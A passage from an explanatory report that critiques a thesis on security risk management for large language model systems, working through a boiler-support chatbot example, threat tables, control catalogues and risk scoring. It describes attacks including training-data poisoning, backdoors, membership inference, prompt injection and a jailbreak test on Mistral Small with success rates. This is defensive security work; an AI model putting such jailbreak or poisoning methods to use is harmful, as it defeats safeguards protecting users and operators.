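MLSI.SR.9 needs a number, because a model nearly always reveals a little about its training data. The company can set aside 500 tickets that it never uses for training and compare them with 500 similar tickets that it does use:

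- **MLSI.SR.9:** If a test attack through the public interface wrongly identifies no more than 5 of the 500 unused tickets as training data, it shall correctly identify no more than 15 of the 500 training tickets. *Test:* run at least two current attacks against each new version, with only the access that a customer has.

An attack no better than guessing would pick out about as many training tickets as unused ones, or about 5. The limit of 15 allows for chance variation. Overall accuracy would be a less useful measure, because an attack could do little better than guessing on most tickets and still identify a few customers with near certainty, in which case the company would have failed to protect their privacy.

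Passing this test shows only that the chosen attacks failed. The company should record which attacks it used and repeat the test when researchers publish a better attack.

### Rows with a doubtful asset

Some rows link a threat to a business asset that it doesn't harm. In model extraction (IT.T.5), an attacker copies a model by querying it. Karagjaur records this as a loss of confidentiality for input data, but the attacker wrote the queries and learns nothing about anyone else's inputs. The thesis's impact statement concerns the model and possible loss of intellectual property, so the row belongs under parameters or intellectual property. The side-channel version of the same attack, MP.T.2, already appears under parameters.

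The mistake could change a decision. Suppose a company has a valuable private model that answers questions about public laws, and the company rates the confidentiality of users' questions at 0. Anyone following the table would conclude that model extraction doesn't matter.

Property inference (IT.T.6) also appears only under input data, although the attacker learns general facts about the training data. At the boiler company, an attacker might learn what proportion of tickets mention gas leaks. An employee responsible for the tickets who checked only the training data table would miss this threat.

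These entries are partly defensible. If a company retrains its model on users' messages, input data becomes training data, so an attack that reveals training data can also reveal earlier input. This could justify listing property inference, model inversion and membership inference under input data as well as training data, but only for systems that learn from their users. It doesn't justify listing model extraction under input data.

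Denial of service and denial of wallet both appear as losses of availability for input data, but neither fits well there. During an overload, customers still have their questions but can't get answers, so the company should list denial of service under the process of answering customers. Denial of wallet harms the company's budget first, and the assistant may keep working. Jailbreaking also fits poorly, because the asset list doesn't include output.

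The fault in MP.T.2 is simpler. The system asset cell repeats the name of the threat instead of naming the component the attacker exploits. That component is the processing hardware, as the appendix confirms and the "PH" in the requirement code suggests. A spreadsheet that restricts this column to names from the asset diagram would prevent the error.

### Deciding how to treat each risk

Every row in the seven tables has a requirement, and in ISSRM, requirements follow from a decision to reduce a risk. A team that copies the tables unchanged has therefore decided to reduce every risk in them, probably without discussing it. Karagjaur intends users to assess the risks and then select only some of the requirements, but the tables have no column for recording this decision.

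The boiler company should add one. Four of its entries might be:

| Threat | Treatment | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDE.T.1 Embedding inversion | Avoid | Stop storing embeddings of customers' questions | Delete the existing store and its backups, then remove it from the asset diagram |
| TD.T.5 Poisoning | Reduce | Control which tickets enter training and test each new version | Requirements MLTS.SR.1a and MLTS.SR.1b |
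| IT.T.8 Denial of wallet | Transfer | Move to a hosting contract with a fixed monthly price | The hosting company bears the cost of excess use |
| IP.T.1 Fingerprinting | Retain | Accept that outsiders may discover which published model the assistant uses | Review the decision if an attack on that model becomes public |

Each decision can affect other risks. The hosting company will probably limit use under a fixed-price contract, so an attacker who could previously have run up the bill could now use up the limit and leave customers without answers. The team would have to look at denial of service again. The embeddings presumably saved computing time, so the assistant may be slower without them.

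Transferring a risk shifts the financial cost to another party, but the harm may remain. If someone steals the support tickets, insurance might pay the company's fine, but the thief would still have customers' addresses. Insurance is therefore useful alongside protective controls for an asset with a confidentiality level of 2 or 3, but it is a poor replacement for them.

For each retained risk, the table should record who accepted it, why, and a review date. That person should have the authority to accept the possible loss. Otherwise, threats that nobody has examined can end up labelled "retain". The company should treat all four decisions as provisional until it has scored the risks.

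### From requirement to control

Karagjaur's next step is to choose controls from lists in the appendix, which have 24 entries for poisoning, 19 for jailbreaking and 25 for the general adversarial attack. The lists are useful for ideas but need a lot of editing.

Some entries are duplicates. The poisoning list includes Reject On Negative Impact twice. This method measures how each training example affects the model's accuracy and discards harmful ones. According to the thesis, it requires a lot of computing, which would be a serious obstacle for a large language model. Other entries were designed for different technologies. One defence against adversarial input changes the order of radio units in a telecommunications system, which can't work for text, as the thesis acknowledges. The jailbreak list includes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. This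 may protect a customer's question from the hosting company, but it wouldn't stop the customer from asking for something dangerous.

The boiler company can shorten each list with four questions:

1. Which vulnerability in the threat record would this control remove or reduce?
2. Does it work with text and with this kind of model?
3. Can the company install it, or would the model's publisher or host have to?
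4. Could it make another risk worse?

The thesis's table of extracted data gives denial of wallet the same seven controls as denial of service, including limits on each user's requests and automatic allocation of more computing resources. Request limits help with both threats. Extra resources keep the service running during an overload, but the company pays for them, so they make denial of wallet worse unless there is also a spending limit.

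Limiting each user's requests makes the system harder to overload, reduces the bill an attacker can run up, and slows attackers who collect answers to build a copy of the model. The company should enter this control in the table once and link it to all three requirements. If it later relaxes the limit for a large customer, it can see which risks to review.

Two threats have no controls in the appendix because their source papers gave none. For model manipulation (MP.T.3), the team can derive controls from the vulnerabilities, which are unauthorised access to the model and the lack of an integrity check. The boiler company could restrict who may replace the parameter file and have the server check the file's digital signature before loading it. Controls for the general cyber-physical attack (IT.T.11) are harder to derive because its vulnerability could be any flaw in any software or hardware.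 The team should replace it with specific threats, such as an attack through an unpatched web server.

For MLTS.SR.1a, the company could use an approval screen in the support desk's software. When someone approves a ticket, the software computes a hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text) and adds it to a signed list. The retraining job computes the hash again and rejects any ticket whose hash doesn't match. The key used to sign the list is a new system asset, so the team adds it to the diagram and looks for threats to it.

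This control uses ordinary security technology, as many of the best choices will. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes threats for which patching, firewalls and similar defences may be enough from those that need specialised methods such as adversarial training. It also reports that the most frequent vulnerabilities in 854 machine learning code repositories included denial of service, poor input validation and buffer overflows, all familiar from other software. These counts cover reported flaws and don't measure how often attackers use them. The study also relied on a language model to extract information from papers, and it wrongly lists GPT-2 as a convolutional network, so its finer classifications need checking. Still, a company should probably patch its libraries before it buys a specialised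 defence.

### Taking controls from maintained catalogues

As with threats, the company should prefer catalogues of controls that an organisation maintains, and check the current version of each before copying anything.

| Catalogue | Version to start from | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | The current website, with the date of reading | Finding controls for a named threat |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, December 2025 | Checking for missing requirements |
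| MITRE SAFE-AI | The latest report on MITRE's website | Linking attacks in ATLAS to general security controls |
| NIST control overlays | Discussion draft, January 2026 | Adapting general security controls to AI |

The OWASP AI Exchange, which is separate from OWASP's Top 10 list, is the easiest to use with a threat table. Its *AI Security Overview* includes a "periodic table" of threats and controls, and more detailed pages cover general controls, threats through input and threats during development. An older PDF edition has separate overviews for generative models that a company trains or fine-tunes and for those it uses unchanged. The boiler company would need the overview for fine-tuned models. The PDF's steps for selecting threats and controls include verifying what outside parties are responsible for, which can keep the company from building a control that its host already provides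 or wrongly assuming that the host provides one.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, publishes requirements rather than a list of technical controls. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, December 2025) has 13 principles in five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. ETSI's earlier technical specification, TS 104 223 (April 2025), also has 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, and the deadline for countries to withdraw conflicting national standards is 30 September 2026. A company that still uses a checklist based on TS 104 223 should compare it with the newer text.

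Principle 5 of the standard is to identify, track and protect assets, so it fits asset-based work well. The boiler company can match each of the 13 principles to rows of its table. Principle 13 covers the disposal of data and models, but none of the 28 rows has a threat dedicated to this. The company might add the threat that someone recovers private tickets from an old model on a discarded disk. A companion document, TR 104 128, gives examples of implementation, and another, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

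Even a current standard can cite an old edition of another document. EN 304 223 cites the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks, although NIST (2026) uses the 2025 edition in its work on controls. The team should therefore check the versions of both the catalogue and the documents it cites.

NIST and MITRE both build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems in general. MITRE's SAFE-AI framework maps threats against AI systems to controls in that catalogue. NIST is writing *overlays*, which select controls for a particular situation and explain how to adapt them. In the proposed format, each entry gives the control's code, the stages of the AI life cycle where it applies, any assumptions, advice on adapting it, and the code of a relevant attack. For example, AC-06, "Least Privilege", applies continuously, and the advice is to give users,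 services, models and data pipelines only the access they need.

These overlays are far from finished. NIST planned to issue the first full drafts by June 2026 and complete the series in 2027, but on 20 October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest document. NIST had just renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" because an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old name, so a search should include both names.

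The outline is for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, and the overlay for generative AI is due later. The boiler company can still borrow from it, since NIST says organisations may take as many or as few suggestions as apply to them. The outline names most of its candidate controls without explaining which attacks they address, but their titles suggest some matches:

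| Threat | Candidate controls from SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| TD.T.5 Poisoning | SI-10(05), restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats; CM-05, access restrictions for change |
| TD.T.2 Membership inference | SI-19(06), differential privacy |
| MP.T.3 Model manipulation | SI-07, software, firmware and information integrity |
| IT.T.7 Denial of service | SC-05, denial-of-service protection |
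| MLMDP.T.1 Supply chain attack | SR-04, provenance; SR-11, component authenticity |

NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and has installed the "moderate" set of SP 800-53 controls, so the overlay may include an enhancement to a control without the control itself. Small companies should check the moderate set first, because a company that installed only what was in the overlay could end up with advanced monitoring of a server that anyone can log in to.

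For every control it adopts, the company should record the catalogue, its version, the control code and the date the catalogue was read. When a new version appears, someone can check the existing entries against it instead of starting again.

### Checking the links

The links between threats, requirements and controls are not one-to-one, so gaps are hard to find if the team puts all the codes in one cell. The team can find them more easily by keeping separate lists of threats, requirements and controls, with two more lists for the links between them. Each line in a link list contains one pair, such as "TD.T.5, MLTS.SR.1a". The team can then use a spreadsheet to find any code that lacks a link.

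Karagjaur's tables and appendix show what these checks can find:

| Check | Rule | Faults in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan threats | Every threat has a business asset, a valid system asset and a treatment; every threat to be reduced also has a requirement for each system asset it names | MP.T.2 has no valid system asset; TD.T.4 and TD.T.5 lack a requirement for the model; no row has a treatment |
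| Requirements without controls | Every requirement has at least one control and a test | PH.SR.1 and MLM.SR.3 have no control; none of the 24 has a test |
| Controls without a threat | Every control reduces a vulnerability in a listed threat | The jailbreak list includes homomorphic encryption, which does not address a harmful prompt |
| Criteria without a threat | Every criterion that matters for a business asset has at least one threat, or a reason for having none | Six of the 21 combinations of asset and criterion have no threat |

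The six gaps are the availability of parameters, the integrity and availability of both intellectual property and embeddings, and the confidentiality of the development process. Karagjaur describes the consequences of all six losses elsewhere in the thesis, and even describes an attacker who encrypts the parameter files so that the company can't use them. But no row contains this threat, so it has no requirement or control. The literature review behind the tables concentrated on attacks specific to machine learning, and ransomware is an ordinary attack that also works on model files.

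Automatic checks can't detect whether a link makes sense. The requirement for denial of wallet, MLSI.SR.7, would pass them even though the five controls listed for it in the appendix are for embeddings and were misplaced. Someone who didn't fill in the table should read a sample of rows aloud in this form: "This control reduces this weakness, so this attack is less likely to harm this asset." If the sentence sounds wrong, the row usually contains a bad link.

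If a control has no threat in the table, the team should find out why the control exists before deciding whether to remove it. The boiler company may keep chat records because a regulator requires them, and it should then write that reason beside the control. A control may also address a threat that someone forgot to list, which the team should then add to the table. If nobody can give a reason for the control, the company can consider removing it after checking that no other system depends on it.

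## Deciding which threats and controls apply to a given system

Karagjaur's 28 table rows describe large language model systems in general, and few real systems have every component the rows cover. The boiler company could waste months on requirements for components it doesn't have. It could also drop a real threat because nobody could find information about the component involved. That is usually the worse mistake, so the team should require stronger evidence to remove a row than to keep one.

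### The procedure

The team examines one version of one system and records the date, because the answers change whenever the system does.

1. List the system's components from its code, documentation and contracts, and match each one to a system asset in the general model.
2. Keep every threat to a matched system asset, as long as the business asset it would harm is also present.
3. Note which controls already exist.
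4. Test whatever remains doubtful.

Karagjaur follows similar steps but matches only the system assets. Also matching the business assets can remove more rows. For example, the boiler company will still have a database server after it stops storing embeddings, so a team that matched only system assets would keep the row for embedding inversion.

A decision tree on OWASP's AI Exchange website helps with the second step, because it asks how an organisation obtains and uses its model. These are some of the questions, with the boiler company's answers:

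| Question | Boiler company's answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | The publisher trained it, and the company fine-tunes it | A poisoned model from the publisher; poisoning of the company's own data |
| Who runs the model? | The company, on a rented server | Changes to the deployed model |
| Does the system add text to the user's input? | Yes, standing instructions on how to answer | Tampering with those instructions |
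| Is the training data sensitive? | Yes, it contains names and addresses | Leaks through answers, model inversion, theft from the training server |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes, and a web page displays it | Answers that contain malicious code for the customer's browser |

None of Karagjaur's 24 entries covers malicious code in an answer, so using the questions can add rows as well as remove them. For the question about training, OWASP treats "the supplier" and "you" as alternatives. Both apply to the boiler company, so a team that picked only one would miss half of the poisoning threats.

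OWASP then advises asking whether the harm would matter. Model inversion needs no defence if the training data isn't sensitive. Membership inference matters only where being in the dataset reveals something sensitive about a person, as with a dataset of criminals. Being in a dataset of support tickets reveals little more than that someone had a boiler fault. The company should decide whether that is sensitive before it sets aside 500 tickets for the test in MLSI.SR.9.

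The team should repeat the procedure when a prototype becomes a public service. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) explain that a research system typically runs on one machine with a fixed dataset, with people starting each step by hand. A production system takes in live data, retrains automatically and answers requests from outside. Threats that were irrelevant to the prototype may therefore apply to the service.

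### Mistral Small 3.1 as a test case

In April 2025, Karagjaur applied the general model to Mistral Small 3.1, then Mistral AI's latest model with downloadable weights. Its permissive licence, published code and documentation made it easy to examine. Karagjaur scored each of the seven system assets 1 if a real component fully matched it, 0.5 if the match was partial or one component combined several assets, and 0 if nothing matched.

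| System asset | What Karagjaur found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ML system input/API | Published code that defines a chat request | 1 |
| Machine learning model | A downloadable file of weights | 1 |
| Processing hardware | A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, a Mac with 32 GB of memory, or a cloud server | 1 |
| Enabling software components | Mistral's own libraries, or a separate library called vLLM | 1 |
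| Supporting IT infrastructure | The rest of the desktop computer, or a cloud platform's routing, load balancing and monitoring | 1 |
| ML processing system | The whole local installation or cloud platform | 1 |
| Machine learning training system | Tools for fine-tuning, but no description of the original training | 0.5 |

Karagjaur calls the average of these scores "completeness":

completeness = (6 × 1 + 0.5) / 7 = 6.5 / 7 ≈ 0.93

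The result supports the modest claim that most boxes in the general diagram correspond to something real. The score is less exact than two decimal places would imply. On Mistral's hosted platform, a single component combines the hardware, software and infrastructure. Under Karagjaur's rule, those three assets should score 0.5 each, which would lower the total to 5 out of 7, or about 0.71. Karagjaur acknowledges that the scores depend on one person's judgement and that the scale may oversimplify.

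The score also depends on how much the vendor publishes. If Mistral had released no fine-tuning tools, the training system would have scored 0, even though Mistral would have trained the model the same way.

### Measuring coverage in the other direction

Completeness measures how much of the general model appears in the target, but not whether the general model includes every part of the target. A general model with a single asset called "computer" would score 1.0 on any AI system but help an analyst find very few threats.

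A team can fill this gap with a reverse measure, which it might call *coverage*. The team lists the target's components, scores how well the general model represents each one, and divides the total score by the number of components. Karagjaur's evidence about Mistral includes enough components for an example. The scores below use the same scale and are also judgements.

| Component of the target | Matching system asset | Score |
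|---|---|---|
| Chat request interface | ML system input/API | 1 |
| Weights file | Machine learning model | 1 |
| Computer or cloud servers | Processing hardware | 1 |
| Libraries that run the model | Enabling software components | 1 |
| Routing and load balancing | Supporting IT infrastructure | 1 |
| Fine-tuning service | Training system | 1 |
| Moderation service that detects harmful content | ML system input/API, but only as a filter | 0.5 |
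| Monitoring tools that record prompts and answers | Supporting IT infrastructure, but with no threat to the records | 0.5 |
| Outside tools that the model can call | None | 0 |

coverage = 7 / 9 ≈ 0.78

The fine-tuning service gets a full score here because the general model includes fine-tuning. Karagjaur gave it only half a point because it was the only part of the training system with any documentation.

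The zero is the most useful result. Mistral's code for a chat request has optional fields named `tools` and `tool_choice`, which let a developer specify which other programs the model may use. Karagjaur prints this code to justify the input interface's score of 1. The missing component was therefore visible in the printed code, but a completeness score could not reveal it because the general model did not include tools.

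The coverage figure depends on how finely the team divides the system. If the team listed three tools separately, coverage would fall to 7 out of 11, or 0.64, with no change in the system. The team should pay more attention to the components that score below 1 than to the average. Each of these components needs a new system asset, or a written reason for leaving it out.

A team that isn't sure what to list can start from the 15 components that Bitton and colleagues identified, using Uber's and Google's machine learning platforms as references. Some are easy to forget, such as the store of old model versions and the trial of a new model on a small share of live data. The list dates from 2021 and doesn't cover prompts or tools, so the team has to add those. Eight of the 15 components, including data labelling and offline testing, would fall inside Karagjaur's single training system, so excluding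 that asset leaves a large part of the pipeline out of the analysis.

### When the supplier's training is undocumented

Karagjaur's thesis treats threats to the training system as inapplicable to Mistral Small because that system matched only partly. This does not follow, because an attacker could have poisoned the training data whether or not Mistral published a description of the process. The missing documentation only limits what a customer knows about the training.

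Karagjaur in effect treated a score of 0.5 as 0, so the exclusion is also too broad for the part that Mistral did document. A company that uses the fine-tuning tools on its own data can end up with a poisoned model if someone has tampered with that data.

The final list is also inconsistent because it includes general poisoning (TD.T.5) but excludes backdoors (TD.T.6), although a backdoor is a form of poisoning. Backdoors and poisoning that makes the model useless (TD.T.7) are excluded because their entries list only the training system, whereas the entry for general poisoning also lists the model.

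A customer can't secure Mistral's training servers, but it still suffers if the model turns out to have a backdoor. The requirement to secure those servers should therefore be given to someone else rather than dropped.

According to *Threat Modeling for AI*, companies often use a supplier's model because training one from scratch is so expensive. They can record what they assume about the supplier as inherited capabilities.

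According to AI News, ETSI's standard EN 304 223 requires an organisation that chooses a poorly documented model or component to justify the decision and document the security risks. In Karagjaur's analysis, by contrast, poor documentation shortened the list of threats.

The boiler company can reduce its uncertainty about the published model, though each of the available measures has limits:

- It can ask the publisher where the training data came from, who could change it and how the publisher tested the result. OWASP warns that providers are typically not very open about their security measures, so the answers may be thin.
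- It can check that its copy is authentic. This is often difficult, because most models come without cryptographic signatures or a list of their components, as SC Media reports, quoting OWASP. Even a valid signature wouldn't rule out poisoning before the publisher signed the file.
- It can run its own 200 safety questions on the model before fine-tuning, although these would probably miss a backdoor.
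- It can try to remove hidden behaviour by further training, because it has the weights. Customers of a hosted model usually can't do this. OWASP suggests it only for organisations with the necessary expertise.
- It can prepare to replace the model. AI News says that the ETSI standard requires recovery plans that can restore a "known good state". An earlier version of the boiler assistant wouldn't qualify if it came from the same published model, so the plan might be to switch the assistant off and send customers to the telephone line.

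After these checks, the company may reasonably decide to use the model. Its table should then list the poisoning threat as accepted, with the reasons, rather than omit it.

### Controls that already exist

Karagjaur keeps jailbreaking on the list of threats to Mistral Small but calls it "less applicable" because Mistral offers two defences. One is the moderation service, which an application can use to filter messages. The other is an optional guardrail, which puts a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) in front of each message to encourage safer behaviour. Karagjaur also considers poisoning, denial of service and denial of wallet less applicable if the user installs monitoring tools.

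A threat can still apply after a company has protected itself against it. For example, customers can still attempt a jailbreak when the guardrail is on. If the team deleted the jailbreak row from the threat table, nobody would know why the guardrail was there, and a developer who found it annoying might switch it off. The row should stay and record whether each control is available, whether the company has switched it on, and whether anyone has tested it in this system.

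The distinction matters for Mistral's defences because both are optional. Unlike a preventive control, a monitoring tool that records tokens and cost can alert the boiler company to an inflated bill only after some of the money has been spent, and only if someone reads the alert.

### The jailbreak test

Karagjaur last tested jailbreaking, which was a practical choice because anyone with access to the model can submit a prompt and judge the answer. But jailbreaking was also one of the least doubtful threats on the list. Testing membership inference would have been harder but more informative, because the evidence for that threat came from other kinds of model.

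The test used 100 prompts drawn at random from JailBreakV-28K, a public collection that covers five jailbreak methods and 16 safety policies. Karagjaur submitted all of them to Mistral's hosted service, first without the guardrail and then with it, and judged the answers by hand. Because 27 of the prompts depended on an accompanying image, only 73 were usable.

| Result | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
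|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 57 (78%) | 51 (70%) |
| Partly harmful answer | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Model resisted | 15 (21%) | 21 (29%) |

This leaves no doubt that the threat applied. How much the guardrail helped is much less certain. With only 73 prompts, chance could have moved either percentage by several points. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

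Here *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is 73, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 67–86% without the guardrail and 59–79% with it. These intervals overlap a good deal, so the two totals are not enough to show that the guardrail had any effect.

A better analysis would use the fact that both runs had the same prompts. Most prompts probably gave the same result twice and so say nothing about the guardrail. Only those that changed matter, and McNemar's test compares how many changed in each direction. The thesis prints totals, from which a reader can work out that six fewer prompts produced harmful answers, but not how many changed. Several splits would fit:

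| Harmful only without the guardrail | Harmful only with it | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the guardrail did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 9 | 3 | 15% |

At the usual 5% level, the improvement would be statistically significant only if no prompt that got a harmless answer without the guardrail got a harmful one with it. At least one prompt could easily have changed this way by chance, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

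A paired analysis therefore needs the result of every prompt in both runs, and preferably several runs in each setting. Whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which setting produced them. Karagjaur published the prompts and responses, so someone else could at least match the existing pairs. If the real split was 9 to 3, a new test would need nearly 200 usable prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

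Even a real improvement of eight percentage points would do little against a persistent attacker. If three different prompts each had an independent 78% chance of success, at least one would work 99% of the time. With a 70% chance each, at least one would still work 97% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts are not fully independent.

These results describe one hosted service in April 2025, and Karagjaur notes that Mistral may have changed the model or its defences since. They shouldn't appear in a current threat table as the success rate of jailbreaks, even for Mistral's products.

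More recent advice supports this, but includes no measured success rate. In the August 2026 version of the AI Exchange, OWASP tells designers of systems that can take actions to assume that prompt injection can still succeed after the supplier has trained the model to resist it and the application has filtered its input. OWASP therefore recommends limiting the damage a manipulated model can do. It also advises against enforcing access rules through instructions to the model, because anyone who manipulates the model can bypass them. Mistral's guardrail was an instruction of this kind. If the boiler company uses a similar one, it should use it to reduce the number of bad answers and never as the only barrier to a dangerous action.

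The company also needs its own test. A public collection of jailbreaks contains requests that most people would consider harmful, but the company is mainly worried about gas. OWASP suggests looking first for tests by the supplier or others, then commissioning new ones based on what counts as harm in the particular use. For the boiler assistant, these would include attempts to get instructions for bypassing a safety device.

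### Four possible outcomes

The team can now give each threat one of four outcomes. To choose one, it needs to know whether the conditions for the attack exist in this system, whether the loss would matter, and who can change the vulnerable component.

| Outcome | When to use it | What the team does | Example at the boiler company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | The conditions exist, and the company can change or configure the weak component | Writes a requirement for itself, or records another treatment | Someone poisons the support tickets |
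| Applies through a supplier | The conditions exist, but the weakness is in something another organisation controls | Asks for evidence or contract terms, and limits the damage on its own side | Someone poisoned the published model |
| Does not apply | Evidence shows that a necessary condition is missing or that the loss would be harmless | Records the evidence and the date | Embedding inversion, after the company deletes its embeddings and backups |
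| Unknown | The team can't establish whether the conditions exist | Names a person to find out by a set date, and treats the threat as applying until then | The server's owner may keep copies of customers' questions |

"Unknown" refers to the conditions for an attack. The boiler company doesn't know whether anyone poisoned the published model, but it does know that the model was trained on data other people controlled, so the threat applies through a supplier. If a threat arises in both the company's work and a supplier's, as poisoning does here, the team should enter it twice, because different people have to deal with each part.

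The outcomes also depend on how a company runs the model. Karagjaur drew separate diagrams for a local copy of Mistral Small and for Mistral's hosted service but produced only one list of applicable threats. Under the four-outcome rule, the lists would differ:

| Threat | Karagjaur's verdict | Local copy | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD.T.6 Backdoor | Does not apply | Applies through a supplier | Applies through a supplier |
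| IT.T.3 Jailbreak | Less applicable | Applies if other people can use the model | Applies |
| MP.T.3 Model manipulation | May apply | Applies | Applies through a supplier |
| IT.T.8 Denial of wallet | Less applicable with monitoring | Does not apply if nobody charges by use | Applies |
| IT.T.9 Poisoning through user input | Less applicable with monitoring | Does not apply unless the user retrains on messages | Unknown until the user checks whether Mistral trains on them |

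The contract may settle the last entry. OWASP considers it rare for suppliers to train on customers' input, but its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* warns that unclear terms can lead to a model's operator training on an application's sensitive data. It recommends reviewing suppliers' terms regularly. The customer should also ask how long the supplier keeps messages, what it logs and where the model runs. A "private instance" may mean only that the customer has its own API, while the model runs on the vendor's shared machines.

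Suppliers and customers miss some threats because each expects the other to deal with them. SC Media describes attacks known as ShadowRay, which researchers uncovered in early 2024. The attackers broke into thousands of servers that used Ray, an open-source program for running AI work across many computers. Ray didn't require users to log in by default, and its creators regarded security as the user's responsibility, but many organisations connected it directly to the internet. A customer might have written "applies through a supplier" beside this threat and waited for a fix that the supplier had no plans to make. The company should use that outcome only after the supplier has confirmed in writing what it will do, and should assume until then that the work is its own.

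## Scoring risks and choosing between controls

After the boiler company removes the threats that don't apply, it still has more risks than it can reduce at once. It needs a way to rank the risks and a way to compare controls. Karagjaur provides neither, but suggests that future work could add estimates of likelihood and impact to the tables.

Refsdal, Solhaug and Stølen (2015) point out in *Which Measure of Risk Level to Use?* that there is no agreed way to measure risk. CyBOK's *Risk Management Governance* describes risk estimation as combining likelihood with severity, in either numbers or words, but Refsdal et al. note that cybersecurity also has definitions with three or more factors. ISSRM, for example, uses likelihood, vulnerability and impact.

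### The ISSRM metrics

Mayer derived the ISSRM metrics from two goals, to reduce risk as much as possible and to spend as little as possible doing so. He then compared these metrics with those in eight standards and methods.

| Concept | Metric |
|---|---|
| Business asset | Value |
| Security objective (one criterion applied to one business asset) | Security need |
| Threat | Likelihood |
| Vulnerability | Vulnerability level |
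| Event | Potentiality |
| Impact | Impact level |
| Risk | Risk level |
| Risk treatment and security requirement | Risk reduction and cost |
| Control | Cost only |

Controls have no risk reduction of their own because many of them do nothing alone. In Mayer's example, a requirement to filter network traffic needs both a firewall and someone to maintain it, so nobody could say how much risk the maintenance alone removes.

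Mayer leaves the scales to each organisation but gives an example. A thief could enter an architecture firm's offices and steal its technical plans. The likelihood is 2 on a scale from 1 to 3. The vulnerability is 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, because nothing effective stops people from walking in. This gives the event a potentiality of 3 out of 5. The plans' confidentiality has a security need of 4, so the impact is 4 and the risk level is 12. Two formulas fit these numbers:

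event potentiality = threat likelihood + vulnerability level − 1

risk level = event potentiality × impact level

Subtracting 1 makes the potentiality scale start at 0. The firm then spends $8,000 on doors that open only with a badge. The vulnerability falls to 0, the potentiality to 1 and the risk to 4, a reduction of 8.

Level 0 has to mean that an effective control is in place but might occasionally fail. Some risk remains at this level, and in ISSRM a threat with no vulnerability to exploit creates no risk. If there is no weakness at all, the team should mark the threat as not applicable instead of scoring it.

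### Scoring a poisoning risk

The boiler company uses slightly longer scales than Mayer's and gives each level a rough numerical meaning:

| Level | Likelihood: how often someone tries | Vulnerability: chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% |
| 1 | Once in 100 years | 5% |
| 2 | Once in 10 years | 20% |
| 3 | Once a year | 50% |
| 4 | Ten times a year | 90% |

For poisoning of the support tickets (TD.T.5), the team expects about one attempt a year, so the likelihood is 3. The retraining job accepts every ticket without a check, so the vulnerability is 4. The impact comes from the security needs that the team has already set. Poisoning harms the tickets' integrity, at level 3, and their availability, at level 1. The team follows EBIOS and takes the higher of the two:

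potentiality = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6

risk = 6 × 3 = 18, out of a possible 21

The company is considering two requirements. MLTS.SR.1a requires an employee to approve tickets before training. If 1,000 tickets a month contain repair advice and each takes two minutes to approve, approval takes 400 hours a year and costs €12,000 at €30 an hour. The team judges that this requirement would lower the vulnerability to 2. MLTS.SR.1b requires an engineer to check each new model's answers to 200 safety questions. At three minutes an answer, this costs €3,600 a year, and the team judges that it would lower the vulnerability to 3.

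| Option | Vulnerability | Risk | Reduction | Yearly cost | Reduction per €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket approval | 2 | 12 | 6 | €12,000 | 0.50 |
| Safety questions | 3 | 15 | 3 | €3,600 | 0.83 |
| Both | 1 | 9 | 9 | €15,600 | 0.58 |

The safety questions give the most reduction for the money, but they leave the risk at 15. If the company tolerates no risk above 12, they aren't enough by themselves. The company should set this limit before calculating any ratios, because a cheap control with a small effect can easily have the best ratio.

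The table also understates the value of ticket approval, which reduces the risk of backdoors too. When a requirement serves several threats, the team should add up the risk reductions across all of them and count its cost once.

Some controls limit the harm from an attack without making the attack less likely to succeed. For example, the assistant could answer every question about a smell of gas with the emergency telephone number. Poisoned tickets would corrupt the model as easily as before but would be less likely to injure anyone. If the team always copies the impact from the security need, this control appears to achieve nothing. MEHARI, one of the methods that Mayer reviewed, records an "intrinsic" impact and then lowers it to reflect measures that contain or repair the damage. The boiler company could add a column for this reduced impact.

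### Why multiplying levels can mislead

The levels are ordinal, meaning they rank things without showing how far apart they are. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the levels treats them as real quantities, which can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose that a typical loss at impact level 1 costs the company €1,000, and one at level 2 costs €500,000. The team scores an overload of the assistant and a theft of the ticket archive:

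| Risk | Likelihood | Vulnerability | Impact | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 × 90% × €1,000 = €9,000 |
| Theft | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 × 5% × €500,000 = €25,000 |

The overload has the higher score, although the theft would cost nearly three times as much in an average year.

Differences between scores are no more reliable. Lowering the vulnerability from 4 to 3 cuts an attacker's chance of success by 40 percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to 0 cuts that chance by only 4. Both changes take one point off the potentiality, so a ratio such as "reduction per €1,000" gives them the same weight, even though one may lower the chance of success ten times as much as the other.

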